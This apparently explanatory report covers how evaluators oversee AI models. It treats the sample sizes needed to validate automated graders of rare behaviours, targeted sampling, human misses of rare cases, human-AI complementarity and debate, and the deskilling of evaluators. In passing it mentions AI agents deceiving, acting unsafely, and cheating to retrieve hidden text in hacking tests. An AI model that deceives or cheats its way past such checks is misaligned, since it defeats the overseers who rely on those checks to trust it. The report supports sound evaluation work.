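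The check set has to be large for rare behaviours. Dobi and colleagues point out that if a behaviour appears in one transcript in 1,000, a grader that wrongly flags just 0.1% of innocent transcripts will produce about as many false alarms as real finds. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below *q* takes about 3 ÷ *q* cases without an error, so showing that the grader's false-alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 innocent transcripts with no false alarms.

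Finding out how many real cases the grader misses is even harder. If the grader catches 90 of 100 real cases, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is about 83% to 94%. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a real case, people would have to read about 100,000 transcripts to find those 100. At ten minutes per transcript, that is roughly ten years' work for one person.

Pinterest reduces this work by sampling suspicious posts more heavily, then giving each one less weight in the final estimate. Suppose evaluators have a million transcripts, and a simple filter marks 10,000 as suspicious. They read 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 990,000. If they find 90 cases among the suspicious transcripts and none among the rest, they can estimate that the suspicious group contains 900 cases. But finding none in 1,000 of the rest only rules out a rate above about 0.3%, so the rest could still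 contain nearly 3,000 cases. Targeted sampling reduces the reading needed to collect examples, but not the reading needed to show that the transcripts that look harmless are harmless. The examples it finds may also be the easy ones, which would make the grader look better than it is.

Sometimes people would do better to mark answers themselves than to use an automated grader. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of estimating how often a model answers exam questions correctly. People could mark a random sample of the answers, or use their marks to measure a grader's error rates and let the grader mark the rest. The grader reduced the number of human marks needed in only six of 56 pairings of grader and model, and never on questions with images.

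Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a grader that accepted every answer would have done almost as well. Measuring GPT-5.5's accuracy with Claude would have taken about four times as many human marks as measuring it without Claude. Having the grader mark more answers doesn't solve this, because the uncertainty comes from the check set. This result applies only to measuring a single rate. Evaluators can still use a grader to find individual transcripts worth reading, and they can reuse a check set if the grader's error rates stay the same on new models.

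People also miss rare cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. A majority vote helps only when the typical voter is right more often than not. The students were beginners, but studies of radiology and airport baggage screening have also found that people miss targets more often when they are rare.

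In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues got labellers to miss fewer cancerous cells without changing the images that needed labels. They raised the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% in the practice images, on which labellers got feedback. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. An evaluation team could do something similar by mixing planted cases into its readers' work.

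It is tempting to stop checking once a grader has done well for a while. Lijo gives a formula for when this makes sense, assuming that the time it takes to find an error follows a simple random pattern:

error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of missing it − cost of fixing it)

If it takes five minutes to check for an error, ten to fix it and 600 to deal with it later if it's missed, checking is worthwhile only when the model's error rate is above about 0.85%. It would take 352 flawless results in a row to show that the rate is below that. If a missed error took 1,000 hours to deal with, the threshold would be about one in 12,000, and it would take about 36,000 flawless results to show that the model met it. Overlooking a dangerous ability could be far worse than losing 1,000 hours.

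Misplaced trust also makes checkers look efficient, because they check less. Lijo had an AI model check business briefs that each contained nine figures. When the checker was told that the author made mistakes at a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

### When models know more than the people checking them

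A check set can't be more reliable than the people who label it, and models already outperform specialists in some subjects, as o3 did in virology.

Human expertise matters least where a machine can check the answer. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, so the person relying on it needn't be as good a mathematician as the model. In a hacking test, a program can check whether the model retrieved the hidden text. People still have to check that the proof proves the right statement, or that the model didn't get the hidden text by cheating. That usually takes much less skill than solving the problem, but it isn't trivial, as METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

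People and AI can sometimes do better together than either does alone when no machine can check the answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* by having both check 1,918 factual sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Letting people decide those cases raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%.

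People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence as well as the evidence. The benefit of seeing the evidence disappeared as they became more practised.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had less success with tasks closer to an evaluator's work, such as recognising deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. People were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. Always choosing whichever was right would have given 78.0%, but the methods they tried for deciding which to trust did slightly worse on average than relying on the better of the two. Help from the AI also made people worse at catching its mistakes. On questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time alone and 20.6% of the time after seeing its suggested answers.

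The raters came from an online platform, and experienced evaluators might have been less swayed by the AI's suggestions. Still, an evaluation team would be wise to have its experts record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and to send them the cases where the AI's confidence is lowest.

Another idea is to have two AI models argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), reading such a debate raised the accuracy of people without relevant expertise from 41.3% to 57.6%. This is encouraging, although guessing between the two answers would have given 50%. A single AI adviser that argued for one answer didn't help. Weaker AI models that judged the debates had mixed results, and some became less accurate.

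Reviewers don't yet seem to have a reliable way to judge research and safety arguments that are beyond their own expertise. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of research proposals that were identical except for one planted flaw. The models often failed to pick the sound proposal and rewarded specific detail and conventional methods even when those contained the flaw. A real safety argument may have several weaknesses and no sound version to compare it with. *TASTE* found that models also do poorly at choosing between safety research proposals, so an expert who is out of their depth can't simply hand the decision to a model.

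### Whether automation shrinks the supply of experts

New evaluators learn partly by doing work that AI is taking over, such as reading transcripts. If they read only the transcripts that an AI grader flags, they will see only the kinds of cheating it can detect. Experienced evaluators could also lose skills they no longer practise.

The best-known evidence on losing skills comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share of these procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

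The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study was observational, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, notes that the patients, the season or some wider trend could explain the change. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills in this way.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect nearly as large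 as the Polish one. Unlike the Norwegian doctors, who had stopped using AI, the Polish doctors worked in clinics that were still using it for other patients.

AI could also help people learn faster. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study compared only six doctors and used existing records, so differences in talent could explain the result. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found growths in 39.5% of procedures with AI, up from 31.9%. After adjusting for differences between patients, most of that improvement disappeared when the doctors stopped using AI.

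AI could give trainee evaluators planted cases to practise on and explain what they missed, which few mentors have time to do. Trainees would probably learn more if they had to decide for themselves before seeing the explanation. A tool that simply highlights suspicious passages might improve their immediate results without teaching them to find such passages themselves.

Employers may not hire beginners at all if AI does their work more cheaply. Junior jobs in cybersecurity are scarce, which fits this worry, but security employers preferred experienced people long before AI could do junior work.

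An evaluation organisation that stopped recruiting would gradually lose what it had gained from automation. If 15% of its evaluators left each year, a 3.6-fold gain in capacity would be gone in about eight years, and a 1.7-fold gain in about three. Better tools might make up for the losses, but that isn't certain, and by then few people would be left to train replacements.

Keeping people in practice would take much less extra staff time. Suppose AI could take over 80% of the work, and checking its output took 10% of the time needed to do that work by hand. If people still did a tenth of the AI's share themselves, partly as training, the multiplier on each evaluator's output would fall from 3.6 to 2.8. Audits that now need 60 evaluators would need 21 instead of 17, and the work done by hand could also be used to check the graders.
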